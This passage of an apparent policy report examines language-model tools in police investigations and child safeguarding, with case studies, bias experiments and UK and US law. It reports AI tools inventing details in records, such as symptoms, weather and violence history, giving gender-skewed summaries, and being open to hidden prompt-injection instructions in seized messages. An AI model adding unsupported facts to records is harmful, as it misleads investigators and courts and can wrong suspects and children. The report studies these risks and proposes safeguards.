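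Disagreement between answers is more useful than agreement. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, so a dissenting answer nearly always pointed to something worth looking up. Running the same model twice takes less effort and can also reveal disagreements, since the same input can produce different output. An officer learns very little if both drafts use the same words, but if one states that the man tried to strangle the victim and the other that he put his hands on the victim's neck, she knows which minute of the recording to play.

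### Keeping summaries from spreading

Dror's advice to keep findings from one part of a case away from people working on another applies fully to AI, which makes it more urgent. *Evaluating bias in forensic evidence*, a review comparing experts with algorithms, argues that biases in AI come from training data and design but grow through the same channels as human ones. An officer who might once have mentioned a theory to the laboratory over the phone can now use AI to attach a fluent two-page summary to every request. If the summary contains a mistake, the fingerprint examiner, the DNA analyst and the prosecutor will all read it.

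The rule applies to software too. A model that drafts the case summary from an earlier AI summary of the interviews inherits that summary's errors and has no access to what it left out. Each run should start from the recordings, transcripts and documents, and transcripts should be labelled with the program that made them.

### Leads without scores

Investigators can use evidence line-ups, which include known-innocent candidates, almost unchanged for face searches, because the task is still to compare an image with candidates. The faces should appear without scores or background notes, since both swayed participants in Stewart and Kukucka's experiment.

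Adding known-innocent people or shuffling the order works less well for other kinds of leads. A tool that reads the file might suggest speaking to the neighbour, tracing a man named in a message, and checking who else had a key. Officers would have to bother any innocent people added to that list. Shuffling it would discard the tool's ranking, which may be the best guide to which leads to follow when there are 50 and time for only ten.

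One compromise follows the worksheet that Quigley-McBride and colleagues applied to the Mayfield case. Software shuffles the top ten leads and hides their scores. The detective records the evidence for each lead and how promising it looks. She then sees the original ranking and explains in writing any change she makes to her own assessments. The display should also show what evidence produced each lead. Otherwise, if the tool ranked the former partner first because of his conviction, a detective who already had the conviction in mind would count it twice.

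The known-innocent idea can carry over to AI as a control search. Suppose a tool flags as threatening 40 messages that the former partner sent in the month before the attack. If the officer runs the same prompt on an ordinary month a year earlier and it flags 35, the 40 are less incriminating.

### Asking the model to argue the other side

Considering more than one hypothesis can change the conclusion of an investigation, according to research that Dror cites. A language model makes this easy, because it can set out the case for any theory in seconds. How much this helps depends on what else the investigator sees on the screen.

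In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 British adults sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme linked some of them. The AI help, taken from GPT-4, was right 70 per cent of the time. One group received a recommendation, a second a recommendation with an explanation, a third a recommendation with a tool for exploring alternatives, a fourth only the tool, and a fifth no help.

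The groups were about equally accurate but differed in how much evidence they needed before saying that the theme was there. On the researchers' scale, a recommendation lowered this threshold by 0.19 compared with no help, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. The threshold still fell by 0.21 when people saw alternatives alongside a recommendation. It fell least, by 0.09, when people explored alternatives without a recommendation. That fall could be due to chance, but the study is too small to rule out a real effect, which could be as large as 0.2.

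If detectives behave like these volunteers, a tool that announces a likely suspect and then lists other possibilities will still make them more willing to accuse. Their overall accuracy might not change, but more of their mistakes would be false accusations. Knowledge of the task did not protect the participants in Benk and Miller's study. The group that explored alternatives on its own was also the slowest, taking 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for the group given a plain recommendation.

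The other approach is to have a model argue for the defence. Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, note that models learn criminal law largely from judgments, which usually give the prosecution's account of the facts. They had a model decide in turn whether the act was a crime, whether something such as self-defence justified it, and whether the defendant was responsible. At each step, the same model also took the role of a defence lawyer looking for reasonable doubt, then reconsidered its decision.

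The defence role had a large effect in both directions on a set of Chinese cases, which included guilty cases that other researchers had rewritten to make the defendant innocent.

| | Innocent defendants the model found guilty | Guilty defendants the model found not guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Without the defence role | 53% | 4% |
| With the defence role | 11% | 34% |

The model made fewer errors in total, but the main change was in the kind of error it made. Jeong and Lee describe the defence lawyer as a counterweight, not as a way to improve the reasoning. They also tested the method on about 3,400 real Korean acquittals, where it wrongly convicted 17 per cent of defendants, compared with 83 per cent for a rival system trained on the rewritten cases. That test contained only acquittals, so a system that acquitted everyone would have scored perfectly. The models were small ones from 2024, and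 current ones would probably make fewer errors of both kinds.

A model told to find either guilt or doubt will find it, so detectives should not ask for a verdict. They can instead use a separate conversation for each hypothesis and ask, in the same words each time, for the passages that support it and the passages that count against it. The length of each list means little, but a strong passage that appears in only one of them is useful. Detectives should also give the model the interviews themselves, because if it works from the police summary, the arguments for and against will both rest on one side's account.

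### Output that leads back to the evidence

For AI, the most useful safeguard may be one that takes the reader back to the original evidence, because most of the others depend on it. A reviewer cannot verify a summary blind, or give a proper reason for changing their mind, if finding the original passage takes half an hour. Forensic laboratories never needed this safeguard because examiners look at the evidence they report on, such as a fingerprint.

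In source-linked output, each statement links to the exact page, message or minute it came from, so people can look it up. The best version quotes the source's words, because ordinary software can then confirm that the quotation appears in the file. This check catches all invented quotations, but not a true quotation taken out of context, a wrong speaker label in the transcript, or a passage the tool never selected. Asking a model to cite evidence also does little to keep it impartial. In the tests with the false note, a checklist that made the model cite something for every requirement cut harmful reversals only from 18 to 16 per cent.

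Participants in the workshop who tried out video summaries strongly preferred time-stamped bullet points to polished narratives. One explained that readers are less likely to infer things from plain points than from a narrative. A narrative has to connect events, and the connections often introduce a theory of what happened. For example, "He went to the house, armed with a bottle, after she ignored his calls" implies a motive and a plan that are missing from three points giving the times of the calls, the time he arrived and the words "he had a bottle in his hand".

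Ogbonna and colleagues also want outputs to describe events without interpreting them, for example by stating that a suspect "walked in the room at 5:03pm" rather than that the suspect walked in suspiciously. Calder and colleagues ask why developers can't show officers the raw information instead of a text about it. Developers often could do this for a list of calls or a set of timestamps.

The preference for bullet points comes from discussion and a short trial, and the workshop did not measure whether officers made fewer mistakes with them. Bullet points can also mislead. "Neighbour saw him leave" omits the neighbour's doubt in either format, which is another reason to quote the original words.

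The workshop's other main proposal was friction, meaning small obstacles that make officers think. In the experiment described by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people corrected fewer errors when correcting took extra effort. The tool should therefore make it slightly harder to accept a line than to change it, for instance by requiring the officer to open the passage before keeping the statement. Forces that judge their tools by time saved will want to remove this feature first. Ogbonna and colleagues warn that faster work may only mean that officers have stopped checking. They also recommend that officers regularly do the task without AI, so that they keep the skill to notice when it is wrong.

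### Keeping the prompt and the version

Laboratory notes let a second examiner see what the first one did. For a language model, the equivalent record is the prompt, the files it received and their order, the model's name, version and settings, and its unedited first output. If any of these is missing, a later reader may be unable to tell whether a false detail came from the officer, the software or the source.

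The original output is the most important record to keep, because rerunning a saved prompt may give a different answer and the same model version may no longer be available by the time of the trial. This is true whether or not the law requires drafts to be kept. Saving the prompts as well would let a force find out how often its officers ask leading questions, which at present it can only guess.

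### Forty thousand messages

Suppose the police download two years of messages from the former partner's phone, 40,000 in total. Reading them all at ten seconds each would take 111 hours.

Before searching, the detective writes down the explanations she can think of. He may have gone to the house to attack someone. He may have gone to talk, and fought back after the brother swung first. Or the second man may have struck the blow. Beside each, she notes what sort of message would support it and what sort would count against it. Then she reads the week around the attack in full. The two years of messages average about 55 a day, so the week comes to fewer than 400, which take about an hour to read.

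Now she uses a fixed prompt to find every message that mentions the woman, her brother, the house, the evening of the attack or anyone who was with the phone's owner that night, and to extract the time, sender and exact words of each. The prompt does not mention planning, violence or the conviction. The software processes each conversation separately, so that the contents of one do not affect the results for another. There is a small risk that a message contains hidden instructions written for the software, which can override the prompt.

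Suppose the search flags 600 messages. The detective reads each one with the messages before and after it, which takes five hours at 30 seconds each. One message, sent the day before the attack, reads "I'll bring the bottle". It would look like evidence of a plan on a list, but the thread shows that the sender was replying to an invitation to a birthday dinner.

To check what the model missed, she takes a random sample of 300 from the roughly 39,000 messages it did not flag. People may read less carefully when they know a system has raised no concern. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding an AI system's uncertain predictions from clinicians reduced the harm from wrong predictions but led to more missed cases. So she mixes in 50 flagged messages, shuffles the pile and gives it to a colleague who has the list of hypotheses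 but does not know which messages the model flagged. This takes another hour.

If the colleague finds nothing relevant among the 300, the detective can say with 95 per cent confidence that no more than about 1 per cent of the unflagged messages are relevant, which still allows for nearly 400 missed messages. This is because, if a share p of the unflagged messages were relevant, the chance of drawing none in 300 would be (1 − p)^300, which is about 4.9 per cent when p is 1 per cent. If the colleague finds one relevant message, the limit rises to about 1.6 per cent, or more than 600 messages, and the detective should widen the prompt, run it again and draw a fresh sample.

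A model's average accuracy across a whole phone can hide poor results on one type of material. *Digital Forensics in the Age of Large Language Models* (2025) mentions a pilot in which a model ranked chat logs in other languages below English ones, which delayed the examination of relevant messages in Arabic. It gives few details, but the risk is easy to check by sampling each language separately. If 2,000 of the unflagged messages are in Polish, a random sample of 300 from all the unflagged messages will include only about 15 of them. Even if none of those 15 is relevant, 18 per cent of the Polish messages, or about 360, could still be. Voice notes and pictures also need their own samples.

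The exercise takes about seven hours, against 111 for reading everything, but it can't be relied on to find a particular message. If the model missed 20 relevant messages, a sample of 300 would have only a 14 per cent chance of including any of them. To be confident that the model had missed fewer than 40, the colleague would have to read about 2,800, which would take a full day. If the defence is that the second man boasted about the attack in a message months later, the police will have to search for him by name and number and read everything he sent. A keyword search can also miss relevant messages, and the same sampling method would estimate how many.

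## Do safeguarding investigations need different safeguards?

The detective can spend seven hours reading the 40,000 messages because the police can bail the former partner in the meantime. The social worker responsible for the woman's six-year-old son may have to decide by evening whether he can sleep at home that night. The social worker also acts on suspicion, a family court needs only the balance of probabilities, and police in England can take a child to safety for up to 72 hours without asking a court. Much of the social worker's information comes from records that other people wrote over several years at the boy's school, his GP surgery, the housing office and the police.

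Some forensic safeguards, such as evidence line-ups, prevent false matches partly by making examiners more cautious. In safeguarding, caution can leave a child in danger. Suppose a social worker thinks leaving an abused child at home is four times as bad as removing a child who was safe. She should act once the chance of abuse passes 20 per cent, because at that point the two expected harms are equal (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1). A procedure that makes her wait until the chance is 40 per cent will spare some families a wrongful removal but leave some children with an abuser. Procedures that make the record more accurate help her more than procedures that make her slower to act on it.

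### What social workers have seen

The main British evidence on AI in this work comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society. Its researchers carried out 39 interviews, mostly with social workers who had used AI transcription tools in adults' or children's care in England and Scotland. They also spoke to managers who buy the tools and to experts from industry and universities. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) reports that the study covered 17 local authorities and that 85 authorities used one particular tool in 2025.

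Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, described the errors in *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a webinar run by CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care. One social worker found that the tool had added symptoms of suicidal ideation to the record of a conversation in which nobody had mentioned them. The social worker removed them before filing the record. If they had stayed in, a colleague would have had to act on them. Other interviewees found the wrong people's names, or details about the weather and pets that obscured the real concern about intense arguments between a child's parents. One called the tool's language about children in her care "horrific".

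Some social workers spent two minutes scanning a draft for glaring errors, then pasted it into the council's system. Others went through it line by line and saved no time. None believed that errors had survived in their own records, but some thought they had seen AI errors in colleagues' records. Those colleagues were presumably just as confident, so a social worker's confidence is weak evidence that the check worked. The interviews can't show how often errors survive. Bruff said this is hard to establish because councils mostly evaluate the tools by how much time they save.

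Most interviewees were enthusiastic about the tools, which is understandable given that, according to Parker, social workers spend only about 20 per cent of the week in direct contact with the people they help. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, told the CELCIS webinar that staff in a pilot had saved up to nine hours a week. His council trained 1,100 people but did not require them to use the tool, and about 300 use it regularly.

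In the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026), ministers cite a pilot in Swindon's adult social care that cut administrative time by 63 per cent. That figure probably comes from the time taken to write up an assessment, which fell from four hours to one and a half (62.5 per cent). The assessment conversation also fell from 90 minutes to 30. Half an hour may be enough for someone who needs a handrail, but a frightened person may not mention violence until 40 minutes into a safeguarding visit, so a council should not count the hour cut from such a visit as a saving.

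Morgan's council uses Magic Notes, which writes summaries and so selects which parts of an hour's conversation go on file. That makes it more than the Dictaphone and typist in one that Morgan describes. Durham University's *Ambient scribes as narrative technologies* reports a similar argument about AI note-takers in medicine, that they work more like a second clinician in the room than a stenographer because they select, filter and reformulate. A social worker who thinks she is proofreading a typist's work will look for wrong words and may not notice that a whole topic is missing.

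### The same person as a man and as a woman

Some distortions are invisible even to a social worker who checks every line. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias*, took a London council's care records for 617 older people and made a copy of each with the person's gender swapped. He then had four language models summarise both versions: Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both from 2024, and the same companies' older models, BART and T5. According to Digital Health's *AI used by local authorities may introduce gender bias in care*, this produced 29,616 pairs of summaries, or 48 for each person.

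Gemma's summaries differed by gender more than those of the two older models, with statistically significant differences in how they described physical and mental health. Llama 3 showed no such difference. The title of LSE's own announcement, *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care*, indicates that the bias was against women.

With nearly 30,000 pairs, a statistical test can detect very small differences, so significance alone doesn't show that any woman would have received less care. But the bias could matter in practice because a social worker sees only one version of the summary. If a model describes a woman as managing well but would have described a man with the same record as struggling, both descriptions may be defensible, and the social worker would have no clear error to correct in hers.

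A council can find this kind of bias only by running the comparison itself before it buys the tool, and again whenever the supplier changes the model. Gemma and Llama 3 came out in the same year but gave different results, so a result for one model does not carry over to another. Newer models have replaced both, and nobody appears to have repeated the test on children's records. Such a test could swap the mother and father in old case files and check whether the summaries still blame the same parent for failing to protect the child.

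### One wrong line, three documents

Suppose the social worker visits the boy on Monday with a transcription tool running. She asks what he did on Saturday when the shouting started, and he says, "I hid." The tool's draft describes this as something he does regularly, and she approves it.

Agencies then repeat the line in the documents they produce for every serious case. A chronology is a dated list of important events, drawn from several agencies' records. A case conference brings those agencies together to decide whether the child needs a protection plan. If the council goes to court, it compiles the documents into a bundle for the judge.

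| Document | Wording | How a reader is likely to take it |
|---|---|---|
| Visit note | "He hides when his mother's former partner visits" | The boy's own account |
| Chronology | "Child disclosed that he hides from former partner" | A formal disclosure |
| Conference minutes | "School shares concern that he is afraid of former partner" | A second agency's independent view |
| Court bundle | A statement that cites all three | Three sources that agree |

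The school's concern has a real basis, because the boy's teacher had noticed he was quiet on Mondays. But she read the chronology before the conference, and only then connected his quietness with the former partner. Her contribution is an example of what Dror calls a bias snowball.

Suppose the rest of the evidence puts the chance of continuing violence at home at 10 per cent, and a child living with it is four times as likely as another child to say that he hides from the man. One such remark would raise the chance to 31 per cent, but the boy never made it, so the chance is still 10 per cent. Three independent pieces of evidence of that strength would raise it from 10 to 88 per cent, enough for a family court but not for a criminal conviction.

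An omission spreads just as easily. If the boy had said he hid from his uncle, and the note left out the uncle, no later document would mention the uncle, and the council might place the boy with him.

People were copying errors from file to file long before AI. *A Forensic Science-Based Model for Identifying and Mitigating Forensic Mental Health Expert Biases* (2025) describes "chart momentum", in which outdated or wrong diagnoses persist in a patient's notes. AI could make this worse when it is used to search complex case histories, which the government's announcement lists among the uses of these tools. A model that searched the boy's file would find the claim in three documents and could cite all of them. No published study appears to have traced an AI error through a real safeguarding case. The forensic psychologists Milne and May write that it is not yet known whether contamination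 compounds as information passes through several AI stages.

Keeping people away from one another's findings, as Dror recommends for police and laboratories, would be dangerous in safeguarding investigations. Inquiries into child deaths in England have repeatedly found that several agencies each knew something worrying and nobody put it together. But agencies can share everything and still form their views separately. A teacher, for example, could write down what she has noticed and send it in before she receives the chronology.

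Each chronology entry should also record who made the original statement, to whom, and at what point in the recording. The conference can then see that the three entries about hiding all come from two words the boy said. If the social worker later corrects her visit note, she needs to send the correction to everyone who received the chronology, because their copies will not update automatically.

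### The boy's own words

A child's exact words are evidence that a paraphrase can destroy. A six-year-old might say, "He done it with the glass thing." If an investigator records this as "The man used a bottle as a weapon," the record contains an interpretation the child did not give. Adult phrasing in a child's account can also be a sign of coaching. If a tool makes every child's account read like an adult's, genuine accounts will look coached, and investigators will lose a way to spot the ones that are.

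Bruff cited research showing that transcription tools can perform worse for people with some accents, with speech impediments or with English as a second language. A tool could turn an adult's slurred answer into a fluent sentence, and a later reader would not know how hard the person had been to understand. Wrong speaker labels are another risk. An adult with a learning disability may attend an assessment with a carer who answers for them. If the carer is the suspected abuser and the transcript attributes the answers to the adult, the file will record the suspect's account as the victim's. The social worker therefore needs to note who spoke, and record any gestures or long pauses, which the transcript may miss.

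Recording can also change what people say. Some social workers told the Ada Lovelace researchers that children who had bad experiences of police interviews were uncomfortable with the device in the room. Other social workers would not use one with an adult who has paranoia or schizophrenia.

Jed Meers, a law lecturer at the University of York, described an experiment with English carers to the CELCIS webinar. His team randomly gave each carer one of three accounts of a care assessment, in which the social worker took notes by hand, used an AI tool and checked its summary, or used the tool with no mention of a check. When no check was mentioned, carers rated the process lower on almost every measure. When the social worker checked the summary, carers rated the AI version above handwritten notes for transparency and for collecting enough information for a fair decision, but below them for privacy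 and some aspects of being treated as a person. These carers were imagining a request for help. A parent who fears losing a child has more reason to worry about a recording, and may say less.

An AI system that talks to witnesses could do more lasting harm, because it can alter what they remember. In Milne and May's ongoing research, people who gave their accounts to AI systems that validated and elaborated on what they said recalled events less accurately and made more errors. Milne and May call the effect on children, trauma survivors and people with cognitive disabilities an urgent unknown. Until someone has studied it, no chatbot should take a first account from the boy. A transcription tool that stays silent during the interview doesn't carry this risk. Reading its summary back to the boy might, since a six-year-old may agree with whatever an adult reads out and later remember it as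 his own.

Human interviewers also contaminate accounts. Dror notes that in child sexual abuse cases, where the child's statement is often the main evidence, interviewers' beliefs can lead them to ask suggestive questions. Milne and May think AI prompts could in theory help interviewers ask open questions. A prompting tool with no access to the case file could not pass on the police's theory. But the prompts would need testing on adults before anyone used them with a child.

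### What to read before knocking

Dror writes that social workers should use LSU-E, the expanded form of linear sequential unmasking, when they visit a home to decide whether to remove a child. They would begin with what they see and hear, and learn other people's theories afterwards. He makes this proposal in a single sentence and does not test it.

The time needed to record observations before reading the AI summary is a small obstacle. After the visit, the social worker can spend ten minutes in her car recording what was in the kitchen, who was in the house, what marks the boy had and what he said. Then she can open the AI summary of the file.

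Withholding family history is a more serious problem. If she arrives knowing nothing, she won't recognise the former partner as a man whose bail conditions forbid him to be there. A small bruise may mean little until she learns that it is the third in a year. Which information is relevant also depends on the question. Dror warns that a pathologist who has seen many homicides by mothers' boyfriends may be too quick to call a child's death a homicide if a boyfriend was looking after the child. The boyfriend's presence matters a great deal in deciding whether the child is safe tomorrow, even though it doesn't help to decide how a bone broke.

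The adaptation of LSU-E to forensic mental health offers a better dividing line. An evaluator assessing whether a defendant is fit to stand trial, for example, would form hypotheses from arrest reports and clinical records before seeing the probation officer's report and earlier evaluators' diagnoses, which are other people's selections and interpretations.

For the boy, this would mean facts before the visit and conclusions after it. Beforehand the social worker would read:

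- the referral in the caller's own words
- the names of everyone living in the house, any bail conditions and any danger to staff
- dated injuries and police call-outs
- anything she needs to know about how the boy communicates

The investigator would see earlier assessments, labels such as "hostile mother" and the AI's account of the file only after she had recorded her own observations. A model could extract the dated facts, each with its source. It might miss an injury, so someone would have to search the health and police records for injuries separately.

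*A Forensic Science-Based Model for Identifying and Mitigating Forensic Mental Health Expert Biases* proposes a method but reports no trial of it. It says that with decades of records it may be impossible to identify the least biasing order in which to read them. Its ranking of sources would also need to change for child protection. It treats surveillance footage, text messages and DNA as more objective than interviews with the child, which distress or a reaction to authority could affect. That order may work for assessing a man after the police have gathered evidence. But many families have no footage or messages, and a social worker who followed the ranking would read the child's words last. She should start with them, in the original recording if there is one.

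When the danger is immediate, the social worker has to act first and the safeguard comes afterwards. The paper describes a useful model from California, where state hospitals withhold the prison department's opinions from the evaluators who decide whether to recommend detaining a prisoner after his sentence. If the police take the boy to safety overnight, a second social worker could review the decision within the 72 hours, starting from the recordings and dated facts without the first worker's conclusion. Few councils have enough staff to do this for every case. They could do it only for removals and for decisions to close a case after an unexplained injury, where a review could catch missed abuse.

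### Who answers for the record

Social Work England regulates the profession, and one of its executive directors, Blackmore (2026), states in slides for Social Work Week that social workers should be responsible for the accuracy of their recordings and for how they use AI. The same slides report that 86 per cent of social workers who graduated in the past five years had no specific preparation for using AI in practice. *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, from the British Association of Social Workers (BASW), relays the Ada Lovelace researchers' warning that social workers could face professional or legal repercussions for errors in AI-generated notes.

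*Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), published jointly by the Department for Education and the health department on 20 November, is the first guidance for England to cover both children's and adults' services. It is non-statutory, and ministers say it sets principles on governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight. Isabelle Trowler, the chief social worker for children, said at its launch that organisations must take responsibility for governing and supporting the use of AI.

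Her emphasis fits the evidence better than the regulator's. An individual social worker can catch an invented symptom in the record of a conversation they took part in, but can't detect a gender bias that appears only across thousands of summaries or withdraw a chronology that six agencies have already saved. The council and its supplier are responsible for both tasks.

Agencies also have conflicting rules. Bruff reported that some police forces ban AI transcription in meetings with social workers and children, and that some councils ban it in statutory work. He added that the tools are subject to medical device regulation in healthcare. Two agencies could therefore leave the same meeting about the boy, one with an AI-written record and the other with a handwritten one. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people* reports the findings of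 the Ada Lovelace Institute, which wants regulators and councils to agree common guidance on using the tools in statutory processes.

Managers' checks will have to change as well. Social Finance's *Facilitating the national conversation on AI in children's social care* (2026) reports on discussions among hundreds of practitioners between June and October. They agreed that professional judgement must stay central, and that quality assurance needs rethinking now that AI helps to write the records. Morgan's managers check that each record is personal to the child and doesn't look AI-written. The note about the boy hiding would pass that check. A manager could find the error only by playing the few seconds in which the boy answers, and only if the council has kept the recording.

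## What do courts, laws and police rules require?

As of December 2026, most rules on language models in criminal cases make a named person accountable for the output. Few specify how that person should check it, and none of the main ones requires officers to record their own assessment of the evidence before reading the model's account of it. The best-supported rules concern record-keeping, because a saved draft lets someone else find an error the first reader missed.

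| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who must check | Drafts and prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure Code, England and Wales | In force, with changes planned | A disclosure officer examines the material police have kept | Police keep draft witness statements that differ from the final version, and prompts if they may be relevant |
| Utah SB 180 | In force since May 2025 | The author certifies having reviewed the report for accuracy | No duty to keep either |
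| California SB 524 | In force since January 2026 | The officer signs that the facts are true | Agencies keep the first draft, but need not keep prompts |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Applies from December 2027 | Trained staff who can overrule the system | Users keep automatic logs for at least six months |

### The pause in England and Wales

England and Wales appear to have no statute written for police use of language models. The closest thing to a ban is a 2026 pause, when Alex Murray of PoliceAI intervened at forces using commercial tools for court statements and similar work. IBTimes UK reported that the forces had started using the tools before anyone had fully assessed them. The pause covers only some uses, and no published text appears to define those uses or set out what a force must show before it resumes them.

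In February the minister Lord Katz (2026) told another peer that a £115 million government programme would ensure rigorous testing of police AI tools before operational use. Forces could evidently still adopt a commercial product without waiting for the programme.

Murray also told the Financial Times, in an interview discussed in Hacker News' *Police in England and Wales told to halt AI use*, that every force would have a policy on Copilot telling staff to "Check everything that it produces". Such a policy leaves each officer to decide what checking means. Simon Thorne argues in Police Professional that reading the output and finding it reasonable does not provide the same safeguard as comparing it with the evidence. The experiments with planted errors support his argument, as does the example of the social workers who scanned a draft for two minutes before filing it.

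The government, police chiefs and the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) have developed a Joint Operating Procedure on using AI in investigations, according to the Home Office's *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* (2026). Ministers have promised to build on it with a protocol covering human oversight, testing and record-keeping, which prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges will help to develop. "Appropriate human oversight" could mean only an extra signature, and would be a stronger safeguard if the protocol required forces to measure how many planted errors their officers catch.

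The prosecution service's published rules for itself are more general, committing it to using AI ethically and to improving efficiency (CPS, 2025). Rose (2026) reported in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* that the service has since put fictitious authorities before the High Court more than once. Calder and colleagues found many high-level principles for policing but a gap in specific guidance on how these tools could affect the progress of a case.

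### Drafts and prompts as unused material

The older law on disclosure is stricter than any of this. Under the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996, police in England and Wales must keep material that may be relevant to an investigation and list any of it that the prosecution does not rely on. Prosecutors must then give the defence any of this unused material that could reasonably be thought to weaken the prosecution's case or help the defendant's.

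The Code of Practice under the Act requires police to keep draft versions of witness statements "where their content differs from the final version". Officials wrote this rule with officers' own drafts in mind, but it fits machine-written drafts just as well. If an officer deletes an invented "clear weather" from a statement that ADA drafted, the force should keep both versions.

It is less certain that the duty covers prompts, because it depends on relevance. The Code defines relevant material broadly, as anything that appears to have some bearing on the offence, the suspect or the surrounding circumstances, unless it could have no impact on the case. The prompt in the Gibson case plainly meets that definition. An officer might reasonably think that "put this interview in date order" does not. One person may act as both investigator and disclosure officer, so the person who judges whether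 a prompt is relevant may be the one who wrote it. Requiring police to keep every prompt would remove that conflict.

Keeping a draft does not guarantee that the defence will see it. The defence ordinarily receives a schedule of the non-sensitive unused material, with a short description of each item, and the prosecutor decides which items meet the disclosure test. A defence lawyer would know that software wrote a draft if its entry read "First draft generated by ADA from video interview, later corrected", but not if it read only "draft statement".

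The Code also lets police discard material before some errors come to light. After a conviction, they must keep it until the person leaves custody, or for six months if there was no custodial sentence. A man who was fined after pleading guilty because of a faulty summary could find a year later that the force had lawfully deleted the draft.

The government is meanwhile relaxing the duty to review everything. Jonathan Fisher KC, who reviewed disclosure for ministers, recommended amending the Code to make clear that investigators may use technology to identify relevant material and need not review every item manually. SCL, a society for technology lawyers, reads the reforms announced on 14 July 2026 as the first official approval for prosecutors to identify relevant and disclosable material without any human review.

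Some change of this kind is unavoidable because nobody can read every message on every phone. The evidence supports it only if somebody also checks a random sample of what the software set aside. Fisher's recommendation on relevant material would remove the duty to look at each item without adding a duty to sample, so the promised protocol would have to require sampling and set the sample size.

### Unfair evidence and reliable computers

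Section 78 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 allows a court to exclude prosecution evidence if admitting it would harm the fairness of the proceedings so much that the court ought not to admit it. A judge could use this power to exclude a witness statement that an officer had slanted by giving a language model a loaded prompt.

But the defence has to know about the prompt first, and section 78 applies only to evidence the prosecution wants to use in court. It does not cover a summary that persuaded a lawyer to charge or a defendant to plead guilty.

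Excluding evidence is also a weaker protection in the magistrates' courts, where more than 90 per cent of criminal cases end. In the Crown Court, the judge can send the jury out, read the disputed statement and exclude it. Magistrates decide both whether to admit evidence and whether the defendant is guilty, so if they exclude a statement, they have to disregard something they have already read. Calder and colleagues note that it could still influence them, and research on jurors who heard inadmissible evidence suggests that it often would.

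Under a separate rule, courts presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Until 2000, a party relying on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly, but Parliament repealed that requirement. The UK Government's consultation *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked whether the presumption should continue. The question had become urgent after the Post Office scandal, in which courts convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters largely on figures from Horizon, a faulty accounting system. The consultation has closed, but the government does not appear to have announced a decision.

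Probable Futures, the research project behind the police workshop on AI summaries, argued in its submission that the prosecution and software developers should have to prove that a system is reliable. Sub-postmasters could not rebut the presumption that computers work correctly because they had no access to the evidence that Horizon was failing. The project also wants prosecutors to recognise that the error rates of probabilistic software can help the defence.

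Shifting the burden would help most where the output is itself the evidence, as with a translation of a suspect's messages. But "operating correctly" is a better test for an accounting system than for a language model. Horizon was malfunctioning when it showed money missing, whereas ADA was working normally when it added good weather to a witness's account, because a model that writes likely text will sometimes write something false. A court would learn more by asking how often the tool makes such errors on similar recordings, but no police force has yet published that figure.

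### Two American statutes

Utah's SB 180, passed in 2025, applies to any police report or other law enforcement record that an officer creates wholly or partly with generative AI. The record must contain a disclaimer that it includes AI-generated content, and the author must certify that they reviewed it for accuracy. Every agency must also have a policy on generative AI. The law does not require anyone to keep the draft.

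California's SB 524 requires police reports written fully or partly with AI to say so prominently and name the program. The officer who prepared the report must sign it, verifying that they have reviewed it and that the facts are true. The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report, along with an audit trail showing who used the AI and which video or audio it worked from. Suppliers may not sell the agency's data or use it for their own purposes.

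Both laws rely on a signature, though there is little reason to think that signing makes people better at finding errors. Signing settles who is to blame, which may encourage some officers to check more carefully, but nobody appears to have measured the effect on police reports.

California's rule on keeping drafts is better supported. A defence lawyer can compare the draft with the footage, and a researcher could compare thousands of drafts with the signed reports to see what officers correct. The main gap is that the law requires the audit trail to identify the user and the recording but not to include the prompt, so the prompt that produced the Gibson statement could be lost. An officer could also generate several drafts and choose the most incriminating, while the agency keeps only the first.

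### Suspicion written by a machine

To arrest someone, American police need probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed a crime. A judge who reviews an arrest often has little more than the officer's written account. Ferguson (2025) argues in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* that using AI to draft reports therefore changes the foundation of the legal process. The report may be the only official record of what happened, and it shapes the charge, detention before trial, plea bargaining and sentence. The danger is greatest in misdemeanours and minor felonies, where police and grand juries do little further investigation.

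Ferguson worries that the software will fill gaps in the facts and in the law. If a charge requires that the victim feared immediate injury, a model that has learned how police reports usually read may write that she did. He also contrasts a narrow view of the report as a tool for processing a case with a broader view of it as a way to hold the officer to account. An officer who has to write down why he stopped someone has to produce a reason. If software produces it, the report may justify the stop better than the officer could have.

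Ferguson's argument is about how courts work, and Ferguson doesn't claim to have measured how often AI changes a decision to arrest. But Hertfordshire's tool added an unobstructed view and "a known history of violence", details that would strengthen a weak ground for suspicion.

In November 2026 Daniel Fenzel, a court commissioner in Maricopa County, Arizona, reviewed an arrest in which the officer had disclosed using the AI tool Draft One. According to The Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026), he found no probable cause for the felony, an aggravated assault with a knife. He found probable cause for two misdemeanours, but wrote that the evidence had limited weight because he knew so little about what the AI had contributed.

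The commissioner rejected the felony charge based on facts in the AI-assisted report. It stated that the suspect had made no specific threats and had not moved towards the alleged victim, so there was too little to show that the victim feared immediate injury. His complaint about the rest of the report is a fair criticism of disclosure laws like Utah's, since a disclaimer that AI was involved doesn't show a judge which sentences to doubt.

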